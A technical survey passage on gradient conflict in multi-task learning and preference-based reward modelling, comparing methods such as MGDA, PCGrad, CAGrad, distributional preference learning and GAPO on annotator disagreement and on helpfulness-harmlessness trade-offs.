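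The gradient algorithms also work when people label the same input differently. If two groups disagree about a single pair, MGDA fits all the agreed pairs and leaves the disputed one at its initial score difference. PCGrad gives the same update as summing the two groups' gradients until the cosine between them turns negative.

### Giving each person a head

With separate heads, the model's prediction can depend on who is judging. Suppose the shared network computes one feature, bluntness, and let h be answer A's bluntness minus answer B's. Each person's head is a single weight, so the difference between the two answers' scores is w₁h for Ruth and w₂h for Omar. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proposes a larger version of this design, with several shared features and a short vector of weights for each person.

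The derivatives with respect to h are:

Ruth: −w₁ (1 − sigmoid(w₁h))

Omar: w₂ sigmoid(w₂h)

If both weights are 1, as in the earlier case, the two derivatives have opposite signs. If Ruth's weight is 1 and Omar's is −1, both derivatives equal sigmoid(h) − 1. At h = 0.5, for example, both are −0.38, and a training step for either person increases h. Because the heads are opposed as well as the labels, the two reversals cancel, and the gradients on the shared network have a cosine of +1. Any two weights with opposite signs give the same cosine, though the gradients may differ in length.

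Disagreement along a common feature therefore need not damage the shared representation once the heads have separated. Suppose both weights start at 1 and h starts at 0.5. Omar's label pushes h down with a strength of 0.62 and Ruth's pushes it up with 0.38, so the first step weakens the feature, but it also lowers Omar's weight and raises Ruth's. With a step size of 0.5 for h and both weights, h falls to 0.35 after two steps and then recovers. Omar's weight turns negative on the eighth step, and from then on both people's labels strengthen the feature. Conflict early in training can thus be temporary, although in a real network, which has many features and inputs, the heads may separate more slowly or not at all.

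*Provable Multi-Task Representation Learning by Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Collins, Hassani and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for a nonlinear network with many tasks. Each task is a yes-or-no question about a random input. All the answers depend on the same few features, but each task combines them differently. Training updates the heads once, starting from zero, and then updates the shared layer once. With enough tasks and data, the shared layer keeps the relevant features and discards almost everything else.

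After the first step, each head is a sum of the shared layer's outputs weighted by that task's labels. The labels then affect the shared layer only through products of two labels from the same task, and reversing every label in a task leaves these products unchanged. An annotator who always chose the opposite of Ruth would therefore train the shared layer just as she does. In the experiments, the shared layer found the right features only when the heads were updated first. It also became more accurate when the same total number of examples was spread over more tasks, which is encouraging for panels where many people each label a little. The proof assumes that two inputs with different relevant features are equally likely to get the same label or different ones on a random task, but real annotators agree with each other more than this implies. Collins and colleagues argue that a rougher version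 of the assumption should be enough.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) tested heads with opposite signs more directly, using 60 simulated annotators who judged the same answers and had opposite preferences on 37% of the distinct pairs. The reward model learned one shared direction in the internal representation of a frozen network, plus a personal weight for each annotator. With weights of either sign, it predicted 89% of held-out choices. An earlier method, LoRe, allows only non-negative weights and scored 51%, about the same as guessing. With two directions, LoRe also reached 89%, because it could use a direction and its reverse. A design with personal weights can therefore still create a conflict if it restricts their signs.

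On Community Alignment, a dataset of real people's preferences, the same model reversed the shared direction in only 13 of 1,000 fits to individual users. The conflict that opposite heads solve therefore seems to be rare in this dataset, at least along the main direction that the model learns from everyone.

Annotators who rely on different features, such as arithmetic and tone, are harder to accommodate. If the shared layer can represent only one feature, Ruth's gradient pushes it towards arithmetic and Omar's towards tone, and reversing the sign of one head does not help. In this simple model, one feature works as well for two annotators who always disagree as for two who always agree. The hardest case is two annotators whose judgements are unrelated, so they agree about half the time.

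In *Flexible Multi-task Networks by Learning Parameter Allocation* (2019), a network with four components performed better when two nearly identical tasks shared all four than when each task had two to itself. With unrelated tasks, sharing gave worse results than splitting. A larger shared layer can remove this competition between tasks, but it can't remove the conflict that arises when people label the same input differently and the model isn't given the labeler's identity.

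### Pooled training and Borda count

With only two answers, pooled training reproduces the panel's vote, but with more answers, the outcome depends on all the comparisons together. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooled training ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. The theorem covers any "hidden context", meaning anything that influences a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, missing facts about the user and momentary errors.

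The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a small penalty on large scores, and a model that can give every answer any score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof without the penalty. The derivative of the pooled loss with respect to one answer's score is proportional to

(average win rate the model predicts) − (average win rate in the data)

At the optimum this is zero for every answer. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against the other answers, so the scores must rank the answers by their actual win rates. In the two-answer case, the condition reduces to sigmoid(d) = 0.7. Individual annotators' labels still produce nonzero gradients at the optimum, but these sum to zero for each answer.

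Suppose the bakery prompt has a third answer, C, a slightly worse version of the cautious answer B. Six annotators rank the answers A, B, C, and four rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Average win rate against the other two | Fitted score, with C at zero |
|---|---|---|
| A, blunt | 60% | 1.24 |
| B, cautious | 70% | 1.55 |
| C, cautious but slightly worse | 20% | 0 |

The cautious answer B comes first, although 60% of the panel prefers the blunt answer A. Without C, an inferior copy of B, A would lead by 0.41 points. Adding C puts B ahead because all ten annotators prefer B to C. Halpern and colleagues regard near-duplicates as a particular problem for language models, which can produce many versions of one answer. The ranking also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, since A would come first again if its six supporters claimed to prefer C to B.

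Siththaranjan and colleagues also compare Borda count with average utility, the average benefit of an answer over all hidden contexts. The two rankings agree if the hidden context adds the same kind of noise to every answer, as with simple errors. They can differ when a minority cares much more than the majority. In their example, a college admissions chatbot learns to leave out information about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, because most of its users have high incomes. Suppose the information gives a low-income student 20 units of benefit and everyone else one unit of annoyance. If 80% of users have high incomes, including it has an average benefit of 3.2 units, but the pooled model scores an answer without it 1.39 points higher.

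Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover average utility from comparisons alone. Halpern and colleagues describe a related limit. One comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is evenly divided between strong opposing views. The pooled gradient has the same limitation because it depends only on the share of the panel that chose each answer. An indifferent panel that chooses at random and an evenly divided one therefore produce the same derivative at every d. Under mild conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to distinguish the two populations.

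The Borda theorem assumes that each answer's score can move freely, so it is of little use for predicting damage to shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues discuss how, without this assumption, a reward model that applies one set of weights to fixed features can rank one answer above another even though every annotator prefers the second. The same weights must fit all comparisons, so conflict with other comparisons can override the unanimous preference if that pair has little influence on the overall fit.

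### Reward models that output a distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, an answer's scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the model predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns a probability to each of several fixed score levels. Training maximises the likelihood of the observed choices.

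Neither version removes the conflict between Ruth and Omar. Their losses still depend on a single predicted probability, so their gradients remain exactly opposed. But a wide distribution can show where people disagree. One disputed pair isn't enough to determine the widths, because a 70% preference fits a mean difference of 0.52 with a combined standard deviation of 1 as well as it fits 5.2 with a standard deviation of 10. The model has to learn them from comparisons between each answer and many others.

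Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. With the normal version, the text of an answer explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. The drop revealed a hidden difference between annotators, even though the model was not given the instructions each had followed.

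They then scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply higher on 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving a harmful reply. The version with fixed score levels did so on 13%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. With such a low quantile, the hidden context in which an answer rates worst has something close to a veto. That seems reasonable for dangerous requests but less so for a dispute about tone.

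Later methods refine the distributions. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds two anchors to the version that uses a normal distribution, and trains on pairs that several people have judged, so each label reflects the size of the split. A normal distribution has only one peak, so it cannot represent two camps. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows several peaks, and finds that distributions with several peaks become more common as human raters disagree more.

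### The impossibility result for a single reward

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) analyses groups instead of individuals. The pooled model's best prediction for a pair is the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. The theorem concerns the distance between the pooled reward and the reward that would suit one group.

It assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, φ · ψ, where the feature vector ψ has a length of at most D. It also assumes that one group is uniquely far from the others. The quantity ε measures how much further this group's preferences are from those of a reference group than any other group's are. Then

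‖φ(pooled) − φ(group)‖ ≥ ε(1 − η) / 4D

The mismatch is therefore larger for a group with more distinctive preferences or a smaller share of the data. Suppose a 70% majority prefers the blunt answer with probability 0.9, and a 30% minority prefers it with probability 0.1. The pooled prediction is 0.66, and ε is 0.8. If the single feature is +1 for the blunt answer and −1 for the cautious one, the bound gives a minimum difference of 0.14 between the minority's weight and the pooled weight. The actual difference is 1.43, so the bound is very loose.

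A second theorem extends this to the language model and concludes that a model trained on the pooled reward must fall short of the best model for that group. Two steps in its proof need correction. One uses the bound on the mismatch where it should use the square of that bound, which makes the published guarantee too strong. The other drops a normalising constant, and so overlooks that adding the same amount to every score leaves the best language model unchanged. The conclusion still seems right, since groups that rank answers differently will usually want different models.

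The impossibility theorem is about a single reward that has to match several groups exactly. No gradient algorithm can avoid this limit, because no single φ matches every group, however it is trained. But the theorem holds the features ψ fixed, so it cannot show that disagreement damages them. If each group had its own φ on the same features, the mismatch could disappear.

Chakraborty and colleagues also trained reward models on judgements from two groups of simulated users. One group wanted answers that a schoolchild could follow, and the other wanted answers that only a specialist could follow. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times larger, the model predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. A single model can match only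 one group on a pair they disagree about, so if both groups judged the same test pairs, the results for equal-sized groups imply that they agreed on at least 37% of the pairs.

The proposed remedy first sorts users into clusters by assigning each user to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retraining each model on its own users, and repeating. The language model then trains at each step on the reward of whichever group is currently worst off. On the same two groups, its answers beat the original model's 57.5% and 60% of the time. With a single reward trained on the ten-to-one data, the win rates were 55% for the majority and 45% for the minority.

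MGDA and CAGrad also protect the worst-off task, but they define it as the one that gains least from a step. The MaxMin rule instead looks for the group with the lowest reward, which requires a common scale for the groups' rewards. Preference comparisons don't provide that scale, because adding five points to every score in one group's reward model leaves its predictions unchanged but can change which group counts as worst off.

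## Measured conflict and benchmark comparisons in multi-task learning

The derivations so far concern single pairs of answers and very small networks. Experiments on full-sized networks can show how often gradients conflict in practice and whether the conflict does harm. Most of these experiments use ordinary tasks, such as labelling street scenes or translating text, and many compare the special gradient algorithms with a plain weighted sum.

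### How often gradients conflict

Gradients can conflict within a single task as well as between tasks. One photograph of a cat may show only its eyes behind a plant and another only a ball of fur, so a network learning to recognise cats needs different features for each. Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023) gave this example in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* and measured both kinds of conflict. They compared the gradients of two tasks on the same image, and the gradients of one task on two different images. They used Cityscapes (street scenes in which the network labels each pixel and estimates its distance), NYUv2 (indoor scenes, with the orientation of surfaces as a third task) and the 40 facial attributes of CelebA.

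Gradient directions conflicted about as much between images within a task as between tasks. On Cityscapes, the spread of cosines between tasks lay entirely inside the spread between images, while on CelebA mostly the reverse was true. Elich and colleagues also compared gradient lengths, using the quantity Φ from Yu and colleagues' theorem, which is 1 for equal lengths and close to 0 for very unequal ones. The average Φ was lower between tasks than between images in every setting, and the gap stayed about the same throughout training. Unequal lengths are therefore more specific to multi-task learning than opposed directions, and fixed task weights can correct them.

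Elich and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is coarse. Measurements on single images may understate how much tasks matter, because conflict between images largely cancels out over a batch, while a lasting conflict between two tasks does not. Still, negative cosines between gradients are evidently normal even in a network with one task.

Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, asked whether conflict predicts a worse model. They tracked the share of task pairs with conflicting gradients while training networks of several sizes on CelebA. When conflict was very frequent, the model usually performed poorly, for instance early in training. Below that level, the share of conflicting pairs had little relation to performance. Conflicts often became more common towards the end of training while the loss kept falling.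 The earlier calculation for Ruth and Omar has the same pattern.

The amount of conflict also depends on settings unrelated to the tasks. On Taskonomy, a collection of image-prediction tasks, the learning rate affected the share of conflicting pairs far more than the network's width or depth did. On DomainNet, where a network recognises the same 345 kinds of object in six styles of image, batch size and learning rate both mattered more than network size. Quick line drawings stood out from the other styles at every network size, both for their conflicts and for their results in joint training. The typical level of conflict between two tasks may therefore give some indication of whether they should be trained together, even if the count at a given step does not.

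Mueller and colleagues trained the same image-recognition tasks alongside different sets of partner tasks, and found a case where more conflict coincided with better results. The task of telling kinds of fish apart reached its highest accuracy on new images when trained with the partners whose gradients agreed least with its own.

Conflict seems rarer when large language models learn to predict text. Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *PiKE*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on six languages and a 750-million-parameter model on English text from six sources. The cosines between gradients started high and fell during training, but they seldom dropped below −0.1 between languages and mostly stayed positive between the English sources. PCGrad performed about as well as ordinary mixing because there was rarely a conflict to correct. Li and colleagues instead adjusted each source's share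 of the batch, favouring sources whose gradients were large and consistent. In a model trained on English and Hindi, this raised average accuracy on downstream tests by 7.1% over equal shares, so better weights can apparently help even when there is almost no conflict.

### Plain sums against special algorithms

Yu and colleagues reported that PCGrad had a lower average error than MGDA on CelebA, and a higher success rate than the plain sum on simulated robot tasks. Sener and Koltun had already reported a large gain for MGDA. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) collected the CelebA figures from several papers and added their own. The table shows some of these figures as average error in percent.

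| Study | Plain sum | MGDA | PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sener and Koltun | 9.62 | 8.25 | – |
| Yu and colleagues | – | 8.95 | 8.69 |
| Kurin and colleagues | 9.10 | 9.78 | 9.07 |
| Xin and colleagues, test images | 9.23 | 9.53 | 9.35 |
| Xin and colleagues, validation images | 8.73 | 9.24 | 8.89 |

MGDA beats the plain sum by 1.4 points in Sener and Koltun's results, but loses to it by 0.7 and 0.3 points on the later studies' test images. The last two rows suggest one reason for such disagreements. Researchers use validation images to choose settings and to decide when to stop training, so errors measured on those images tend to be too low. Here they are too low by 0.3 to 0.5 points, which can be as large as the difference between algorithms. Kurin and colleagues note that several multi-task papers, including Yu and colleagues', report validation results.

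Kurin and colleagues trained networks on the plain sum of the task losses, using the usual techniques from single-task training. On CelebA, they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and tried three strengths of weight decay for each method. The plain sum did best with the strongest weight decay, and MGDA did best with a tenth of that. With this tuning, the methods' confidence intervals largely overlapped, and no algorithm consistently beat the plain sum. They found the same on Multi-MNIST, where the network reads two overlapping digits, and on Cityscapes, even though one task's loss there is about ten times the other's.

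For the robot tasks, Kurin and colleagues stored more past experience for the algorithm to learn from, penalised large parameters and normalised the rewards in each batch. With these changes, the plain sum performed about as well as PCGrad on ten tasks. On 50 tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. They suspect that the plain sum did badly in Yu and colleagues' experiments because the rewards were on very different scales. Their CelebA results come from only three runs per method, so they are stronger evidence against a large advantage over the plain sum than against a small one.

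Kurin and colleagues argue that the special algorithms partly act as regularizers, which reduce overfitting. Without dropout or weight decay, the plain sum quickly drove every task's training loss towards its minimum, so conflict was not stopping the network from learning the tasks. The plain sum overfitted sooner than the special algorithms, but stopping it early gave comparable accuracy. They also tested GradDrop, an algorithm that randomly deletes gradient entries to reduce clashes of sign between tasks. A version that ignored the signs did about as well, which suggests that the random deletion helped more than the removal of conflict. Mueller and colleagues doubt that regularization fully explains the results. They confirmed that the special algorithms can stop short of the lowest training loss, but found that this correlated little with which tasks improved.

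Xin and colleagues focused on tuning the task weights. They trained models to translate from English into French and Chinese, two languages they expected to interfere strongly, and used small models to increase the interference. For the weighted sum, they tried nine mixes of the two languages with six learning rates each, or 54 models, and plotted the best trade-offs between the languages. MGDA, PCGrad and GradNorm all gave results on the same curve, so a fixed mix could have produced the same trade-offs. In most runs, the weights these algorithms computed hardly changed during training.

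The result was more one-sided for French and Romanian. The data contained 41 million French examples and 610,000 Romanian ones, and a single fixed mix of about 30 to 70 beat the special algorithms on both languages. Those algorithms ended up weighting the two languages nearly equally and did much worse on new text.

Researchers often try only three learning rates, each ten times the one before. Xin and colleagues simulated nine such searches with different starting values. The best result varied six to seven times as much between searches as between repeated runs of one model with different random seeds. A gain reported after such a coarse search can therefore come from the choice of learning rates, even if every run was repeated with different seeds.

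Training 54 models takes a lot of compute, so an algorithm that found a good compromise without a search over weights could still be useful. But which compromise is good depends on how much each task matters. In Xin and colleagues' experiments, MGDA did better than PCGrad when French made up 90% of the final score, and worse when the two languages counted equally. They also point out that computing separate gradients more than halved training speed, and that using the same time to train a deeper network improved results in both languages.

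A full search over weights is impossible with dozens of tasks or annotators. Royer and colleagues used a method that needs less computation and trains 12 networks in parallel. Every few epochs, it replaces the worst networks with copies of the best and randomly changes the copies' task weights. On DomainNet, the weights it found gave a small network 48.0% accuracy, compared with 46.8% for equal weights and 42.8% for both CAGrad and PCGrad. This gap may overstate the advantage of the weighted sum, because researchers developed CAGrad and PCGrad for several tasks on the same images, while DomainNet has one task on several kinds of image. On CelebA, with the attributes grouped into eight tasks, a variant of the search, equal weights and both algorithms all scored between 91.1% and 91.3%.

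Royer and colleagues also report that the limits of fixed weights caused no problems in their networks, which were much larger than the one in which Hu and colleagues had demonstrated those limits.

### The part played by Adam

The optimizer can also change the result of a comparison. Unlike stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. Elich and colleagues repeated the two-parameter problem that Liu and colleagues had used to show CAGrad's advantage over equal weights. At the original learning rate of 0.001, equal weights with Adam failed to reach the minimum from every starting point within 100,000 steps. At 0.1, equal weights with Adam needed at most 709 steps, compared with 802 for CAGrad. With plain gradient descent, equal weights failed at every learning rate tested.

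They then trained two kinds of network on Cityscapes and NYUv2 with nine ways of combining tasks and ten learning rates. On Cityscapes, every model on the best trade-off curve used Adam. On NYUv2, 27 models on the curve used Adam and seven used SGD with momentum. No special algorithm with SGD beat equal weights with Adam on every measure in any of the four settings. The ranking of methods also changed with the optimizer, so two careful studies could disagree about the best algorithm only because they used different optimizers.

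Part of Adam's advantage may come from how it handles losses of different sizes. Leaving out a few details, its step for one parameter is

−η m / √v

where m is a running average of the gradient and v is a running average of its square. If a constant α multiplies one task's loss, the step on that task's head becomes −η α m / √(α² v), which is the same as before. The shared parameters do not get this protection, because the tasks' gradients add up before Adam rescales them. If Ruth's loss were ten times as large, her own head would take the same steps, but she would pull ten times as hard on the encoder.

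Adam does not explain all the negative findings about special algorithms. Xin and colleagues used SGD with momentum on CelebA, and the plain sum of task losses still performed about as well as those algorithms.

### Results from language models in 2026

Recent work on language models gives new reason to take interference seriously. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, with reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four kinds of problem, either mixed together or one kind after another. The table gives accuracy in percent.

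| Training | Maths | Science | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| Supervised, mixed | 84.6 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| Supervised, in sequence | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, mixed | 85.2 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 15.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, in sequence | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 |

The collapse occurred only when supervised training covered the tasks one after another. Supervised training on a mix of the tasks, the usual multi-task setting, improved all four scores.

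Zhu and colleagues trace the difference to the gradients. Their reinforcement-learning algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of G answers to each prompt and gives each a standardised reward Aₖ, so the rewards in a group sum to zero. If sₖ is the gradient of the log-probability of answer k, and s̄ is the group's average, then

g = (1/G) Σ Aₖ sₖ = (1/G) Σ Aₖ (sₖ − s̄)

The component shared by the answers' gradients cancels out. Zhu and colleagues prove that in reinforcement learning, the average dot product between two tasks' gradients is at most V₁V₂ in size, where V measures how much sₖ varies within a group. For supervised training, the bound is M₁M₂, where M measures the full length of the gradients. They measured cosines between tasks' gradients of around 0.1 for supervised training and 0.001 for reinforcement learning.

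These are upper limits on interference, and a dot product can also be large because two tasks help each other. Zhu and colleagues count any strong similarity between tasks as potential interference, although a conflict is usually defined as a negative cosine. They also tested interference more directly by training a separate model for each task and adding up the changes to the parameters. The combined model kept about 95% of the separate models' performance with reinforcement learning but only about 66% with supervised training.

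A reward model learns from comparisons through supervised training, so it would already have merged Ruth's and Omar's preferences before reinforcement learning, where interference is low, began.

Reinforcement learning has a different problem with gradient lengths. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, trained models with three to seven billion parameters on mixtures of tasks, sampling each task equally often. Squared gradient lengths differed by a factor of up to 15 between programming and mathematics, and up to 33 between simple arithmetic and harder mathematics. The tasks with the largest gradients did not improve the most. Programming was among the slowest to improve, and after the first half of training, arithmetic improved least.

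Wu and colleagues also tried sampling tasks with larger gradients more often. Average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons, in one from 69.7% to 66.0%. Li and colleagues got better models by giving more data to sources with large gradients, but the two results may not conflict, because Li and colleagues' rule also penalised noisy gradients and they were training models to predict text. Wu and colleagues show that gradient size is a poor guide to progress, but they did not test whether equalising the gradients helps, so they do not show how much the imbalance reduces performance.

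Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, studied conflict between prompts in a single task. Developers sometimes train a model for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If p is the probability of solving a prompt in one attempt, the pass@k gradient for that prompt is the pass@1 gradient multiplied by

k (1 − p)^(k−1)

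This factor is never negative, so the two goals never conflict on any one prompt. But for k = 8, it is 3.8 when p = 0.1 and less than a millionth when p = 0.9. Training for pass@8 therefore gives the easy prompts almost no weight. If the hard prompts' gradients conflict with those of the easy ones, the total pass@8 gradient can oppose the total pass@1 gradient.

Barakat and colleagues trained a small mathematics model for pass@8. Over 500 steps, pass@8 on new problems rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The cosine between the pass@8 and pass@1 gradients fell from 0.03 to −0.25. An automatic checker marked every answer, so nobody disagreed about what was correct.

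The strongest recent evidence for a conflict-averse algorithm comes from *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*. It fine-tunes four models on about 1,600 examples translated into eight languages and applies MGDA, CAGrad or PCGrad separately to blocks of parameters. Conflicts were concentrated in certain layers, often the earliest or the last. They were frequent in Llama-3-8B, which started with weaker multilingual skills, and only occasional in Qwen3-8B. All three algorithms beat ordinary training on equal amounts of each language, by 0.8 to 1.8 points on the training languages and 0.9 to 2.7 points on five other languages.

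For the two Qwen models, much of this gain comes from avoiding damage caused by fine-tuning. The smaller model averaged 63.4 on the training languages before fine-tuning, 62.2 after balanced ordinary training, and 63.6 to 64.0 with the algorithms. On the other five languages, it scored 71.2 before fine-tuning and at most 70.8 after. This fits Kurin and colleagues' view of the algorithms as regularizers, and a lower learning rate or fewer steps might have a similar effect. The main comparison also uses equal language weights, whereas Xin and colleagues would have searched for the best weights. The Llama models' gains are harder to attribute to avoided damage, since ordinary fine-tuning already improved their averages and the algorithms improved them further.

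### Why the results differ

Gradient conflict did damage when each training step followed the gradient for only one goal, as in sequential training, or in training for pass@8 when the goal is pass@1. Simply summing the tasks' gradients has worked well in joint training, where each step uses all the tasks. But a company that updates a reward model on one group's feedback and then another's would be closer to the sequential case.

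Measurements on a whole network can also hide local conflict. If two gradients have a dot product of 3 in the early layers and −1 in the last ones, the total is 2, which counts as no conflict. PCGrad applied to the whole network would then leave the gradients unchanged, while PCGrad applied to each block separately would change the gradients in the last layers.

Larger models do not consistently have less gradient conflict. Llama-3-8B is eight times the size of Li and colleagues' largest model but had more conflict, and in Royer and colleagues' experiments, size barely changed how often gradients conflicted. Task similarity and the model's existing knowledge of the tasks seem to matter more. In Li and colleagues' measurements, English and German gradients agreed closely, and the model with better multilingual skills had less conflict during fine-tuning.

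Careful tuning removed most of the early gains on vision and translation benchmarks. The multilingual gains may remain after similar tuning, especially for weaker base models, but an advantage of only one or two points could come from the choice of learning rates and language weights.

### Measuring conflict between annotators

A negative cosine between Ruth's and Omar's gradients would not show that their values differ, let alone that joint training harms either of them. Suppose Omar chooses answers at random, and the model already scores Ruth's choice in some pair higher by d. Her label pushes d up with strength 1 − sigmoid(d), while his labels on average push it down with strength sigmoid(d) − 0.5. Their average gradients on that pair therefore point in exactly opposite directions, although Omar has no preference.

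A measurement therefore needs a baseline, and a natural one is the cosine between two random halves of Ruth's own data. Let μ be the gradient that Ruth would produce with unlimited comparisons, and let σ² be the average squared length of the noise that a single comparison adds. In a network with many parameters, independent errors are nearly perpendicular, so with n comparisons in each half

cosine between the halves ≈ ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + σ²/n)

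If σ² is 100 times ‖μ‖² and each half has 50 comparisons, the baseline is about 0.33. A cosine of 0.3 between Ruth and Omar, measured on the same number of comparisons, would then mean that she agrees with him almost as much as with herself. With two comparisons in each half, the baseline drops to 0.02, and chance could easily make it negative.

The prompts also have to match, since a different mix of prompts can produce a negative cosine too. If Ruth and Omar have labelled the same pairs, the gradient from Ruth's labels on one half of the pairs can be compared with the gradients from her labels and from Omar's on the other half. This comparison is best made both early and late in training. If Omar labels at random, his labels cancel out at the start, when all the score differences are zero, and the gradients from his two halves have a cosine near zero. Later, both gradients push the model's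 scores back together, which can make him look consistent.

Even an accurate measure of conflict would not show whether the conflict makes the model worse at predicting Ruth's choices. An experiment by Mueller and colleagues suggests how to find out. They split a set of clothing images in two and used one half as the main task. Adding the other half as a second task improved accuracy on new images, but adding it with randomly shuffled labels reduced accuracy. For annotators, one could train three versions: Ruth's head alone, Ruth's head with Omar's real labels as a second task, and Ruth's head with Omar's labels shuffled. Each version would need its own search over learning rates and task weights, and would then be tested on held-out choices by Ruth.

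## Experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness as conflicting objectives

Helpfulness and harmlessness often require opposite rankings of the same pair of answers, which ordinary tasks rarely do. PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of about 83,000 entries, gives two responses to each question and labels which is more helpful and which is safer. If a user asks how to pick a lock, clear instructions may be labeled more helpful and a refusal safer. These labels push the score difference in opposite directions, as Ruth's and Omar's do. But as with ordinary tasks, each label is marked with the objective it measures, so the training program can give each objective its own loss or its own reward model.

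### Multiple-gradient descent during reinforcement learning

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, applied MGDA to the stage in which a language model learns from reward models. One reward model scores helpfulness and another scores harmlessness, and PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, produces a gradient for each. Because MGDA usually gives both objectives equal gains, one that is already close to its best holds back the other. The new method, GAPO, therefore rescales the gradients before it looks for their shortest weighted average:

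gᵢ(scaled) = gᵢ / ‖gᵢ‖ᵖ, with p = 1 or 2

Each objective's gain is then proportional to ‖gᵢ‖ᵖ. With the earlier gradients (1, 0) and (−2, 2), the second objective gains 2.8 times as much as the first when p = 1, and eight times as much when p = 2. The idea is that an objective with a larger gradient has more left to learn, but Wu and colleagues found that gradient size was a poor guide to progress in reinforcement learning.

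With two objectives and p = 1, GAPO scales both gradients to length one. Their shortest weighted average therefore always weights them equally, and the update points in the same direction as Nash-MTL's. An appendix gives a different formula that applies these weights to the original losses, which would make GAPO in this case an equally weighted sum of the losses.

To save memory, Li and colleagues used only the gradients of the last layer. Their proof that a small step improves both objectives therefore doesn't cover the rest of the network.

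They trained Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. They then used the same two reward models to score its answers to new prompts from that dataset and to prompts from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset with separate prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness. Higher scores are better.

| Training | Helpful, PKU | Harmless, PKU | Helpful, HH | Harmless, HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
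| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | 1.78 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 9.44 | −5.02 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | −2.53 | 13.07 |
| Safe RLHF (safety as a constraint) | 5.02 | 1.83 | 7.62 | 5.70 |
| Fast RL (adaptive reward weights) | 6.93 | 6.08 | 12.37 | 8.54 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 10.90 | 8.22 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 12.56 | 9.82 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 12.87 | 9.58 |

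GAPO had the best average on both sets of prompts. When GPT-4o judged the answers instead, the version with p = 1 still did well and clearly beat the version with p = 2, so the small differences in the table may depend on the judge.

The HH-RLHF columns also show that the objectives can help each other. The model trained only for helpfulness scored 9.44 on the helpfulness prompts there, lower than Fast RL, MGDA and both versions of GAPO. Training for harmlessness as well seems to have made the model more helpful on these prompts, even without GAPO.

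Li and colleagues left a fixed weighted sum out of the table and compared it only with P-GAPO, a variant that scales both gradients to length one and adds them with weights chosen by the user. P-GAPO mostly did better when helpfulness had a weight of 0.4 or 0.6, and the ordinary weighted sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. All methods shared one learning rate and used no weight decay, so Li and colleagues tuned the weighted sum far less than Xin and colleagues did. The same weight also has a different effect on raw rewards than on gradients of equal length, so four settings per method give only limited evidence for comparing the trade-offs.

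### Conflict-averse descent on preference pairs

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, dispensed with reward models and gave each objective its own DPO loss. In their method, RACO, the user sets weights w₁ and w₂, which define a weighted gradient g₀ = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂. CAGrad's correction to g₀ points along some mixture p₁g₁ + p₂g₂. RACO caps each coefficient at the user's weight before it forms the mixture:

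pᵢ(capped) = min(pᵢ, wᵢ)

Suppose the user's weights are 0.05 and 0.95, and CAGrad computes coefficients of 0.69 and 0.31. The cap lowers the first coefficient to the user's weight of 0.05 and leaves the second at 0.31, so the correction now mostly serves the objective that the user weights more heavily. Chen and colleagues prove that with two objectives, the cap never reduces the guaranteed decrease in the weighted loss at a single step and often increases it. The increase comes from giving less protection to the objective with the smaller weight.

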